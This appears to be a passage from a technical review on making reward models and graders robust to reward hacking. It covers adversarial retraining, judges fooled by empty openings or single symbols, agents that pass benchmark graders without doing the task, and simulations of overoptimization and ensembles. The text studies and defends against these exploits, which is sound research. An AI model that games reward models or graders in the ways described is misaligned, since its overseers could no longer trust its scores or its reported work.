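The simplest measurement is accuracy on the exploit pairs used in retraining, counting a pair as correct if the reward model scores the ordinary response above the exploit. High accuracy shows only that the model fit its training data.

The next step is to test the same exploit on prompts that were not in the training data. If accuracy stays high, the model has done more than memorize the training examples. Developers should collect these test examples without using the retrained model's scores, because keeping only responses it scored incorrectly would guarantee an accuracy of zero.

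To test general robustness, developers have to measure how hard it is to find a new exploit. They train a fresh attacker, such as a new policy, against the retrained reward model and record how many training steps, GPU-hours or hours of a person's time it takes to find one. An independent judge has to confirm that the response is actually poor. Bukharin and colleagues consider a version of this test, which measures how long a policy can train before reward hacking begins, to be the only reliable measure of robustness known so far. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that researchers rarely test whether adversarial training of language models transfers to other attacks, and that some proposals for robust reward models don't include adversarial attacks.

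An attacker usually finds the easiest exploit first, so removing that exploit lengthens the search even if the reward model is no better at detecting other kinds. To measure general robustness, developers should therefore pick a kind of exploit that was absent from retraining and compare how long it takes to find one in the original model and in the retrained model.

Ziegler and colleagues' experiment shows that measuring how long people take to fool a classifier can reveal an improvement that ordinary tests miss. Contractors with a tool that suggested word substitutions took an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes. On ordinary story continuations, however, every version of the classifier missed two or three of 2,447 injuries.

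The main comparison was well designed, because each contractor attacked a randomly assigned classifier each day without knowing which one it was. The search also took longer against classifiers that had trained only on earlier methods of attack, which suggests some transfer between methods. But Ziegler and colleagues didn't time the search for unfamiliar kinds of failure separately, so some of the doubling could be due only to the easiest tricks no longer working.

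### Why raw success is a poor measure

The success rate of a fresh search should not be reported alone, because it depends heavily on how long the attacker searches, and a persistent attacker may succeed against almost any model. For example, Ziegler and colleagues' tool accepted only examples that fooled the classifier under attack, so every classifier failed on 100% of the accepted examples aimed at it, including the one that took twice as long to fool.

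*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same difficulty. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, went through nine rounds of attack and retraining. The attackers used versions of one trick, which leads the program to build a ring of stones and then lose it. The final program beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the program, still won 81% of games against it.

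The nine rounds achieved more than that figure alone suggests, but how much harder the program became to beat depended on how many positions it examined before each move. At 256 positions, the fresh attacker learned to win most games sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the original program. At 4,096, the fresh attacker stalled at a 4% win rate, whereas the original attacker had won 97% of games against the original program.

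A failed search doesn't prove robustness either. Three of the intermediate programs seemed unusually hard to beat, but the last attacker beat all three. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck. Developers should therefore run several searches from different starting points, preferably with more than one kind of attacker.

The interpretation of these experiments also depends on what counts as the same exploit. People regard the different rings as one trick and can easily learn to defend against all of them. The retrained programs resisted the versions they had trained against but lost to new ones. Their learning was exploit-specific if each version counts as a separate exploit, and narrower than that if all ring attacks count as one. Developers should decide how to group exploits before they run the test, because otherwise they can choose the grouping that makes the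 result look best.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a reward model overrates answers without punctuation, and developers retrain it on 1,000 exploit pairs of that kind. The table shows three possible results, models A, B and C. All the numbers are invented, and for simplicity every repeated search takes the same number of training steps.

| Measurement (invented numbers) | Original | Model A | Model B | Model C |
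|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the exploit pairs used in retraining | 0% | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| Accuracy on the same exploit with new prompts | 5% | 12% | 95% | 93% |
| Steps to find any exploit | 200 | 200 | 600 | 2,400 |
| Steps to find an exploit of another kind | 600 | 600 | 600 | 2,400 |
| Searches that succeed within 500 steps | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Searches that succeed within 5,000 steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

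Model A has memorized instances. It has the best accuracy on the training pairs, but it gets only 12% right on new prompts, and an attacker can fool it as quickly as before.

Model B has learned to recognize missing punctuation. An attacker takes three times as long to find an exploit in B as in the original, but only because the easiest exploit no longer works. Finding another kind of exploit takes 600 steps in either model, so the increase doesn't show that B is more robust in general.

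Model C is more robust in general. Its accuracy on the known exploit is slightly lower than B's, but finding another kind of exploit takes four times as long as it does in the original model.

The success rates don't show these differences. B and C look equally secure with a limit of 500 steps, and all four models look equally vulnerable with a limit of 5,000.

To find out whether a gain lasts, developers would have to repeat these measurements as training continues. In model B, robust overfitting might lower accuracy on new prompts from 95% to 80%, while accuracy on the training pairs stayed at 98% or rose. If accuracy on new prompts held steady but other kinds of exploit became quicker to find, the reward model would be losing general robustness instead.

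## Tests against kinds of attack left out of training

Training against one kind of attack usually protects a model well against similar attacks and much less against very different ones. Researchers found this first in image classifiers. Experiments on reward models and automated graders mostly show the same pattern, but their results depend on how hard the attacker searches and how much the test attacks actually differ from the training ones.

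### Image classifiers

*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) compared robustness across several ways of altering an image. Training against elastic deformation, which warps the picture slightly, transferred poorly to other alterations and sometimes made the classifier less robust to them. Conclusions about transfer can also depend on the size of the alterations, so the paper recommends testing each kind at many sizes. The l1 results described earlier fit the pattern of poor transfer, because the network resisted l1 attacks well only after training on them.

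More recent work studies transfer as a separate problem. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trains classifiers against l-infinity attacks only and tests them on 23 types of perturbation. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) adapts a classifier to new threat models as they appear, which is closer to retraining a reward model in rounds. According to that paper, earlier work on continual training stayed within one threat model and varied only how the attack was computed.

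### Reward models under four kinds of attack

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin made the most direct test of transfer in reward models in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They used four kinds of attack:

- Typing errors insert, delete or swap characters and words.
- Gradient-guided swaps replace tokens (words or parts of words) with others that the reward model's own gradients suggest will raise the score. The attacker needs access to the model's weights.
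- Language-model swaps replace words with alternatives that a second language model finds plausible in context, so the text stays more readable.
- Sentence injection adds an unrelated sentence.

They trained a separate reward model, with 3 billion parameters, against each kind except language-model swaps, which they kept for testing. During training, they made one such alteration to each response and added a penalty if it raised the score:

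$$w \cdot \max\big(0,\; R(x, \tilde{y}) - R(x, y)\big)^2$$

Here ỹ is the altered version of response y, and w sets the weight of the penalty. If an alteration raises a score from 1.0 to 1.5, the penalty is 0.25w. There is no penalty if it lowers the score. Another model was trained with a one-step form of PGD applied to token embeddings. Another was trained to give paraphrases similar scores. A combined method used all of these techniques except the paraphrase training.

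This method alters examples during training, so it is closer to adversarial training of classifiers than to the approach of Bukharin and colleagues, who retrain on a stored set of exploits. Because memorizing individual examples would help the model very little, the experiment mainly distinguishes learning that is specific to certain exploits from general robustness.

The test used 100 prompts, each with one good response and three bad ones, that every model ranked correctly before the attack. The search edited a bad response until it outscored the good one or 512 steps had passed. At each step, it scored 256 variants and kept the best 16. Sentence injection instead added the unrelated sentence to the good response, and it succeeded if the score rose at all.

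The table shows success rates at medium training strength, with the average number of edits in brackets.

| Training | Typing errors | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Sentence injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Typing errors | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
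| PGD | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Sentence injection | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

### Success rates and edits needed

Training on gradient-guided swaps made the model somewhat harder to fool with language-model swaps, which it had never trained on, although the success rates alone make the benefit look exploit-specific. The success rate of gradient-guided swaps fell from 95.3% to 68.3%, while that of language-model swaps fell only from 99.3% to 97.0%. But language-model swaps needed 76 edits on average after the training, up from 49. The search can run for up to 512 steps, which is enough to make the extra edits and still succeed nearly every time.

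In computing the averages, Tamber and colleagues counted each failed search as 512 edits. Combined training raised the average for gradient-guided swaps from 94 to 272 edits, but much of that increase comes from failed searches. Among successful searches alone, the average rose from about 73 to about 141. This smaller increase understates the gain because it excludes the responses that had become hardest to attack.

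At the highest strength, training on gradient-guided swaps lowered the success rate of language-model swaps to 89.7% and raised the average number of edits to 140, almost three times the original figure. There may also be a limit to how far this rate should fall. The paper notes that a single language-model swap can be a valid change to the text, in which case a higher score need not be a mistake. A long search can rewrite most of a bad response, and some of the results may really be better.

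An attack's success rate depends heavily on the length of its search. In a test on a retriever (a model that finds relevant passages for a search query), a short search for typing errors that help the attack succeeded 72.2% of the time against the original model and 9.3% against the adversarially trained one. When the search scored 16 times as many variants, the rates rose to 99.7% and 78.0%.

### Which protections transferred

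Tamber and colleagues trained each model at three strengths to see how protection changes with more training. For each prompt, they computed the rank correlation between training strength and robustness. A correlation near 1 means stronger training almost always came with more robustness, and one near 0 means no consistent relationship. The table gives the results for reward models, with the signs in the last row reversed so that a positive number always means more robustness.

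| Attack in the test | Typing-error training | Gradient-swap training | PGD training | Injection training | Paraphrase training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Language-model swaps | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Sentence injection | 0.17 | 0.28 | −0.07 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

Training on typing errors and training on gradient-guided swaps each protected against the other attack almost as consistently as against its own. Both attacks fill a response with small pieces of nonsense, so a reward model may treat them as one kind of exploit. Protection against the more readable language-model swaps was less consistent, and neither method gave much protection against injected sentences. PGD, the standard method for classifiers, transferred weakly. At its highest strength, it raised the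 success rate of sentence injection from 2.33% to 4.01%.

The correlations measure how consistent an effect is, not how large it is. Injection training nearly eliminated successful injections, but its correlation for that attack is only 0.42, probably because the attack rarely worked even without the training.

Injection training also produced the most surprising transfer, since adding a sentence has little in common with replacing words. It raised the number of edits needed for language-model swaps from 49 to 74, about as much as training on gradient-guided swaps did. This is some evidence of general robustness, but the effect is fragile. Stronger injection training protected slightly less against swaps than medium training did. In a reranker, which sorts search results, injection training made gradient-guided swaps a little easier, reducing the average number of edits needed from 62 to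 52.

Ordinary training data may protect against unfamiliar attacks as well as adversarial training does. The paper also tested three public reward models trained on 26 million comparisons, apparently with no adversarial training. Language-model swaps needed an average of 111 edits against the 1-billion-parameter model, 180 against the 3-billion-parameter model and 118 against the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 83 against the model with combined training. Under gradient-guided swaps, only the 3-billion-parameter model took more edits than the model with combined training (308, compared with 272). The comparison is rough because the models differ in more than the amount of data, and the test prompts may also differ. Still, it fits the finding that extra images were the most effective remedy in classifiers.

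### Training a policy against the hardened model

None of these reward models had trained on a policy's exploits, so optimizing a policy against them also tests an unfamiliar kind of attack. Tamber and colleagues trained policies with 8 billion parameters against an ordinary reward model and against models with combined training. In comparisons scored by a language model, the policies trained against the models with combined training won about 46% and those trained against the ordinary model won 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. The average advantage from combined training was between 0.07 and 0.10 on a scale from −2 to 2.

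The gain is small but statistically significant, and better accuracy on ordinary comparisons doesn't seem to explain it. The most strongly trained reward model had a slightly higher loss on such comparisons than the ordinary one, yet its policies still won. The policies trained with hardened models also stayed closer to where they started, which is consistent with finding fewer exploits. But a policy might stay close for other reasons, and the paper does not count exploits in the responses, so the evidence for less reward hacking is indirect.

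### Paraphrases and fixed alterations

Paraphrases gave the weakest protection in those experiments. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, got much better results from them. They trained a reward model on rated responses, with the loss

$$\big(R(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha \big(R(x,y) - R(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

where s is the rating and ỹ is now a paraphrase of y. With α at 10, the setting they mostly used, a difference of 0.2 between the two scores adds 0.4 to the loss.

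They then altered the comparisons in RewardBench in 28 ways that shouldn't change which response is better. The table shows how often each reward model still preferred the better response.

| Category | Standard model, original text | Standard model, altered text | Paraphrase-trained model, original text | Paraphrase-trained model, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
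| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

On Chat Hard, which contains subtler comparisons, paraphrase training roughly halved the accuracy lost when the text changed, from 16.6 points to 8.7. But about half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original text. On Safety, the paraphrase-trained model also lost less accuracy, but it was less accurate on the altered text than the standard model. Absolute accuracy on altered text is a fairer measure of what the training achieved, and it rose by 3 to 4 points in the other categories.

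Many of the alterations differed in kind from paraphrasing, such as putting quotation marks around the text, introducing typing errors or renaming the variables in a program. Others, such as translating a response into Spanish and back, were close to paraphrasing. Wu and colleagues report paraphrases separately. Oddly, on Chat Hard, the accuracy lost to paraphrases barely changed (6.6 points before, 6.4 after), while the average loss from all other alterations fell from 17.1 points to 8.9. So the model had not simply learned to handle paraphrases.

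The training method also mattered. When Wu and colleagues added the paraphrases as ordinary extra examples, without the term that ties the two scores together, accuracy on altered Chat Hard text rose by only half a point. Developers who retrain on exploits usually add them this way.

The difference in attacks probably explains much of the disagreement over paraphrases. Wu and colleagues fixed their alterations in advance and mostly applied the same one to both responses, so they measured whether a ranking stays consistent. Tamber and colleagues searched through thousands of edits for those that raised a bad response's score. A reward model can be stable under a fixed set of changes and still have weaknesses that a search will find. The two groups also gave the paraphrase term very different weights, but these aren't directly comparable because their losses are on different scales.

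Wu and colleagues generated 64 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. A language model judge preferred the paraphrase-trained reward model's choices in up to 59% of cases. Choosing among 64 ordinary responses puts much less pressure on a reward model than training a policy does, because the highest-scoring one may contain no exploit.

### A judge retrained on empty openings

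Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, began with an exploit that a policy had found during training. A language model acted as the judge, comparing each answer with a reference answer and giving a reward if the two matched. The policy collapsed into writing short stock phrases that introduce a solution without giving one, and the judge accepted them. Further tests showed that many judges would also accept a single punctuation mark or a blank space.

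To repair this, Zhao and colleagues had another model write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled these openings as wrong. They then trained a new 7-billion-parameter judge on the openings and 160,000 ordinary examples. They tested it with ten short strings, none of which appeared among the new examples. Six were openings, three of them a word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese or Spanish. The other four were symbols or blanks.

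The retrained judge accepted these strings 0.1% of the time on average, compared with 66.8% for the 72-billion-parameter judge that the policy had fooled. But those two judges differ in size and training. A third judge, built from the same 7-billion-parameter model as the retrained one and trained on the same 160,000 ordinary examples but not the openings, accepted 1.1%, so most of the robustness came from ordinary training for the task.

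Only one of the five test sets, made up of general reasoning questions, left much room for improvement. On that set, the average for the six openings fell from 4.3% to 0.6%, and the average for the four symbols and blanks fell from 6.4% to about 1%. The retraining examples were full sentences, so the repair transferred to strings that look quite different, although these strings also contain no answer.

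In a later test, however, the retraining added almost no protection against newly found strings. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) used an automated search on general-purpose judges to collect many more strings, then tried them on specialized judges. On four datasets, the judge retrained by Zhao and colleagues accepted at least one of these strings for between 2% and 10% of the questions. The rates for a comparable judge trained without the extra openings differed by at most 1.1 percentage points.

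Li and colleagues also retrained a judge themselves, on strings from their own collection. It had accepted strings from that collection for 99.1% of questions, and after retraining it accepted none. But its error rate on a separate set of 572 strings barely changed, going from 30.4% to 32.3%. The judge had learned to reject known strings but not similar new ones, which is a very narrow form of exploit-specific learning. When they chose training strings to cover nine different mechanisms, the error rate on the separate set fell to 10.0%. Judges from another model family generalized well even without this selection, so the same retraining data can lead to different kinds of learning in different models.

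### Graders repaired by attack and fix

Some graders are ordinary programs. If an AI agent has to fix software, for example, the grader may run a set of tests and give full marks when they pass. An agent can sometimes pass without doing the task. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports such exploits in 323 of 1,968 tasks. These graders have no trained weights to overfit, and developers repair them by rewriting code. But a repair can still be too narrow, blocking one exploit and leaving the others open.

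Zhong and colleagues automated the repairs with a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash. One copy looked for an exploit, another rewrote the grader to block it, and the cycle repeated. The attacking copy could read the grader's code, which partly made up for its weakness. They then tested the rewritten grader with stronger models that could not read the code.

On KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors, success rates fell to zero from 76% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 61% for Claude Opus 4.7. On 77 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 39% to 17%. When Zhong and colleagues gave it descriptions of exploits that people had already published, its success rate fell less, from 50% to 39%. They suggest that people found some of these exploits through creative steps that current agents miss.

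In a weaker version of the KernelBench loop, the attacker couldn't read the grader's code and the tasks didn't share repairs. The attacker soon stopped finding exploits, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 76% to 20%, but Claude Opus 4.7's stayed at 61%. The exploits found by one Gemini model were evidently poor predictors of what a model from another developer would find. Testing only with Gemini models would have made the repairs look much more general than they were.

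The repairs also made the graders reject more honest attempts. On Terminal Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%. On KernelBench, the unedited final grader rejected every honest attempt by the two stronger models, because the loop had checked its repairs against only one reference solution. Further edits restored the pass rate to more than 90% while still blocking the tested exploits. Measuring only how many exploits a grader blocks would not reveal this problem, or the similar problem of a reward model that gave low scores to everything unusual.

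In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and a harder test. They first moved the grader into a separate environment that the agent couldn't alter, then used weaker models to find and repair the remaining faults. In the final test, some of the stronger attackers could read the repaired grader's code. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

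| Tasks | Code hidden, before | Code hidden, after | Code visible, before | Code visible, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench | 69.9% | 12.1% | 99.3% | 63.1% |
| KernelBench | 93.1% | 0.0% | 98.1% | 81.1% |
| SETA (automatically generated command-line tasks) | 90.1% | 35.1% | 98.9% | 74.2% |

The repairs held up well against a stronger attacker that had to guess how the grader worked, but much less well against one that could read the grader. The difference was clearest on KernelBench, where one grader had no successful attacks against it when the attacker had to guess but failed 81% of the time when the attacker could read it. A policy is somewhere between these two attackers, because it can't read its reward model's weights but can learn the model's weak points from the scores it receives on a very large number of responses.

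Repeated rounds of repair worked better than one large repair. On Terminal Bench, Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks on each grader and repaired it once, using the same checks to confirm that honest solutions still passed. With the code visible, Opus 5's attacks then succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 63.1% after repeated rounds. On one task, the attacking model found a new way around each repair, and the later ways appeared only because the earlier ones no longer worked.

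The gains also lasted as the rounds continued. With the code visible, Opus 5's success rate was 96.1% after the grader moved to its own environment, 76.8% after two rounds of repair, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen. Later rounds reduced the rate by less than the early ones, but successful attacks did not become more common late in the process, as they did with classifiers.

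## Simulated rounds of retraining with a known true reward

Wolf and colleagues retrained reward models over four rounds and found no late decline in robustness. Overoptimization shrank each round, with most of the improvement coming by the third. They could measure this because, in their simulation, a gold reward model supplied the labels and scored the policy's answers. The result is evidence against robust overfitting across rounds. It is less informative about memorization, because the new training data were ordinary samples from the policy and the experiment did not test held-out exploits.

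### What a gold reward model can measure

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs. They then optimized a policy against one of the smaller models and used the gold model only to measure the true quality of the policy's responses.

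They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score R followed these curves closely:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

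Here α reflects how fast the policy improves at first, and β how strongly overoptimization lowers the score. Both coefficients differ between the two methods. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for reinforcement learning, the gold score would peak at about 5.0 when d is 20, return to zero when d is 55, and keep falling after that.

Labels from a gold model cost almost nothing, so Gao and colleagues could change one factor at a time. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training but did not overoptimize more. The KL penalty did not measurably change the gold score at a given distance, so it worked like early stopping. Aouad and colleagues have since used the same design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6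 to 4 billion parameters.

The design assumes that the gold model's scores match what people want, which is sometimes false. One of Gao and colleagues' examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples, the small reward model picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, which the gold model scored at −0.34. From 30,000, it picked one about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, so the simulation counts this answer as better than the correct one.

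Gao and colleagues' labels were also perfectly consistent, unlike human labelers'. The gold model and the small reward models all came from the GPT-3 family, so they may share mistakes, and an exploit that both score too highly would look like real progress. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people intend.

They also used their formula to predict the effect of retraining in rounds. If a policy covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, its final gold score should be

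$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

With the invented values above, one round covering a distance of 20 gives a score of 5.0, and four rounds covering 5 each give 12.0. Each extra round adds less than the one before. The prediction assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances add up. Robust overfitting across rounds would raise β, which would break the first assumption.

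### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf and colleagues tested repeated rounds of retraining directly. They used AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions and human preferences built for such simulations, and took its 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. The policy had 410 million parameters. Most of the other reward models had 70 million, and some had 160 million.

In each round, the policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled the better one. Wolf and colleagues trained a new reward model on these labels, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 instructions that were not used to train either the reward model or the policy. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds, and one with four.

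They compared several options for each of three choices:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | Latest round only; all rounds pooled; a sample from every round, with the total kept constant | Pooling worked best |
| Which reward to optimize | Latest reward model; mean score of all reward models so far; their lowest score; one model with their averaged weights | Little difference with the smaller reward models |
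| Where the policy starts | The original policy; the previous round's policy; a point between earlier weights and newly trained ones | The original policy was the most reliable |

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence with every method Wolf and colleagues used to combine the comparisons. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed with each round. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained with all of them.

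Pooling's advantage was clearest at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Part of that advantage probably comes from having more data, since the pooled set grew from 1,000 comparisons to 4,000. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models only began to learn much at around 2,000 comparisons, though the threshold may differ for other models. But the amount of data can't explain everything, because the other two options kept the training set at 1,000 comparisons and still did much better in the fourth round than in the first. Collecting comparisons from a policy that has already been optimized evidently helps.

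The policy's starting point mattered most when policies overoptimized. Those that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, partly because long optimization had left their answers with little variety. Starting from a point between the old and new weights gave steady improvement on average, but runs that had overoptimized badly still didn't recover.

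Continuing from the last policy is the option closest to Gao and colleagues' prediction, in which distances add up over rounds. Its failure doesn't refute their formula, because the formula divides a fixed distance into shorter rounds, while Wolf and colleagues ran every round long enough for overoptimization to set in. In the invented example, any round covering a distance of more than 55 would lower the total. Retraining in rounds may therefore require early stopping of the policy as well as new data, unless the policy restarts from its initial state each round.

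### The gap that reopens

An average can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses, which matter most to a policy in training. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distribution of scores from each reward model with the distribution from the gold model. They rescaled both to the same mean and variance and computed the maximum mean discrepancy,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[k(r, r')\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[k(g, g')\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[k(r, g)\big]$$

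where r and r′ are two scores from the reward model, g and g′ are two from the gold model, and k measures similarity, from 1 for identical scores down towards 0 for very different ones. The result is near zero if the two sets of scores are spread out in the same way.

With pooled data and a policy that restarted each round, this gap first closed as the policy's answers came to resemble the reward model's training data. It then reopened far from the starting policy in all four rounds, most quickly in the first. Even the last reward model was reliable only in the region its training data covered.

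The measure can miss errors because it compares sets of scores, not the scores of individual responses. If a reward model gave a good answer −1 and a bad one +1, and the gold model did the reverse, the discrepancy would be zero. In Wolf and colleagues' results, training on the latest data alone gave a consistently low discrepancy in the final round, yet the gold scores were worse than with pooled data. A low discrepancy therefore doesn't prove that the reward model is right, though the reopening gap is still a warning sign.

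### Evidence about memorization

Instance memorization can't explain these gains, because the reward models were trained on one set of instructions, the policies were trained on another, and the gold model scored answers to a third. If retraining had corrected a reward model's scores only for the responses in its training data, a new policy could have exploited it just as much on new prompts.

It is harder to tell exploit-specific learning from general robustness. When the policy restarts from its original weights, each round is a fresh search for exploits. True quality held up in later rounds at distances where it had first collapsed. That would happen if the reward model had become generally robust, but also if retraining had removed only the easiest exploits. Wolf and colleagues did not sort the policies' answers by kind of exploit or hold any exploits out of retraining.

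The runs that used only the latest data also showed little sign of the cycle that Wolf and colleagues had considered possible. If each reward model had learned to reject just the most recent exploit, a policy could have returned to an older one once the old comparisons were gone, and the gold score should have collapsed again. It didn't, although average scores could hide a milder version of the cycle.

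The pairing method also limits what the reward models could learn about exploits, because both answers in a pair came from the same policy. If the policy used an exploit so consistently that both answers contained it, the label would show only which answer was better in other respects, and the Bradley-Terry loss would not train the reward model to score the exploit lower. Developers who pair adversarially found exploits with ordinary responses correct the reward model much more directly. That should make the known exploit easier to remove, but it also gives the model a narrower pattern to memorize.

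Four rounds also don't rule out a later decline, because a reward model that starts with only 1,000 comparisons has a lot to gain from almost any new data. The flattening after round three could be the approach to a stable level or a peak before a decline, and Wolf and colleagues stopped too early to tell which.

### Averaging reward models

Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the weights of reward models from different rounds was little better than using the latest model. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) had reported large gains from weight averaging, but the models it averaged did not come from different rounds of retraining.

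Ramé and colleagues trained up to ten reward models on the same comparisons of summaries. The runs differed in data order, in settings such as the learning rate, and sometimes in the earlier training checkpoint they started from. Their final weights were similar enough to average, though the models made different mistakes. A policy trained against the weight average of six models won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against the best single reward model. A prompted language model judged these comparisons and had also labelled the training data, so the figure measures agreement with that model and not directly with people. Averaging delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it.

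They tested for memorization by swapping 25% of the training labels. The reward models reproduced the swapped labels between about 45% and 49% of the time. The same models were about 77% accurate on validation data, so a model that had learned only the general pattern would have matched a wrong label roughly a quarter of the time. Ordinary training had therefore made the models memorize a good part of the noise. Averaging the weights of two models reduced this memorization a few points more than averaging their scores did, and gave slightly better accuracy on summaries from unfamiliar policies.

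A simplified calculation by Ramé and colleagues suggests why. Suppose each training run picks up a useful feature with probability 0.9 and an accidental one with probability 0.1. If developers average the scores of many models, the features contribute in proportion to those probabilities, a ratio of 9 to 1. If they average the weights instead, the contributions are proportional to the squares, 0.81 and 0.01, a ratio of 81 to 1. The accidental feature contributes less because it has to appear both in the part of the network that extracts features and in the part that uses them, and few runs share it.

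Researchers have averaged models in three ways. With classifiers, they usually average many checkpoints from one run. Ramé and colleagues tried this with reward models, but it was less effective than their main method, which averages the final checkpoints of separate runs on identical data. Within a single run, the early checkpoints were less accurate and the late ones were too similar. Wolf and colleagues averaged one final model per round, each trained on answers from a different policy.

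Wolf and colleagues cite this difference in data as the contrast with earlier work. The difference matters because a four-round average gives a quarter of the weight to the first-round model, which the policy had already learned to exploit. The features needed to recognize a new exploit may exist only in the latest model, and Ramé and colleagues calculate that averaging suppresses features that few models share. Averaging several models within each round would avoid this problem, but neither group tested it. Ramé and colleagues mention changing preferences only as a promising use for averaging.

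### Ensembles

An ensemble keeps the reward models separate and combines their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds and compared three ways to combine their scores. If the five models score a response at 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.8, the mean is 1.6, so one model's large overestimate can still make the response attractive. The worst-case method takes the lowest score, 0.9. The uncertainty-weighted method subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. With a variance of 1.22 and a multiplier of 0.5, the result is 0.99.

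Coste and colleagues used AlpacaFarm's gold model and found that the two cautious methods eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples. The final gold score was about 30% higher than with single reward models when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when a quarter of them were wrong. With wrong labels, taking the plain mean still led to overoptimization.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious methods reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably. When policies were trained on the five models' mean reward with clean labels, the variance among the models nearly tripled because the policies moved towards responses that some models overrated but others did not.

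Ensembles don't help when every member makes the same mistake. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles generalized better when their members were pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately from one pretrained model. But some kinds of reward hacking survived even then, because all the members made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a formal version of this result. As an ensemble grows, its members' independent errors cancel, and the policy converges to the one that is best for their average reward, including any bias they share. Weight averaging has the same limit. Ramé and colleagues note that if every reward model relies on summary length, the averaged model will too.

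This suggests that an ensemble of reward models retrained on exploits would protect best against accidental features that only some members had memorized. If all the members trained on the same list of exploits, they would probably share weaknesses to exploits missing from it.

Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles help when developers periodically retrain the reward model. Wolf and colleagues' results are only a partial answer, because their ensembles contained one model from each round. With 70-million-parameter reward models, the mean did no better than the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, both the mean and the worst-case method improved substantially and, by the fourth round, came close to the results of pooling all the data.

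### How long to train a reward model

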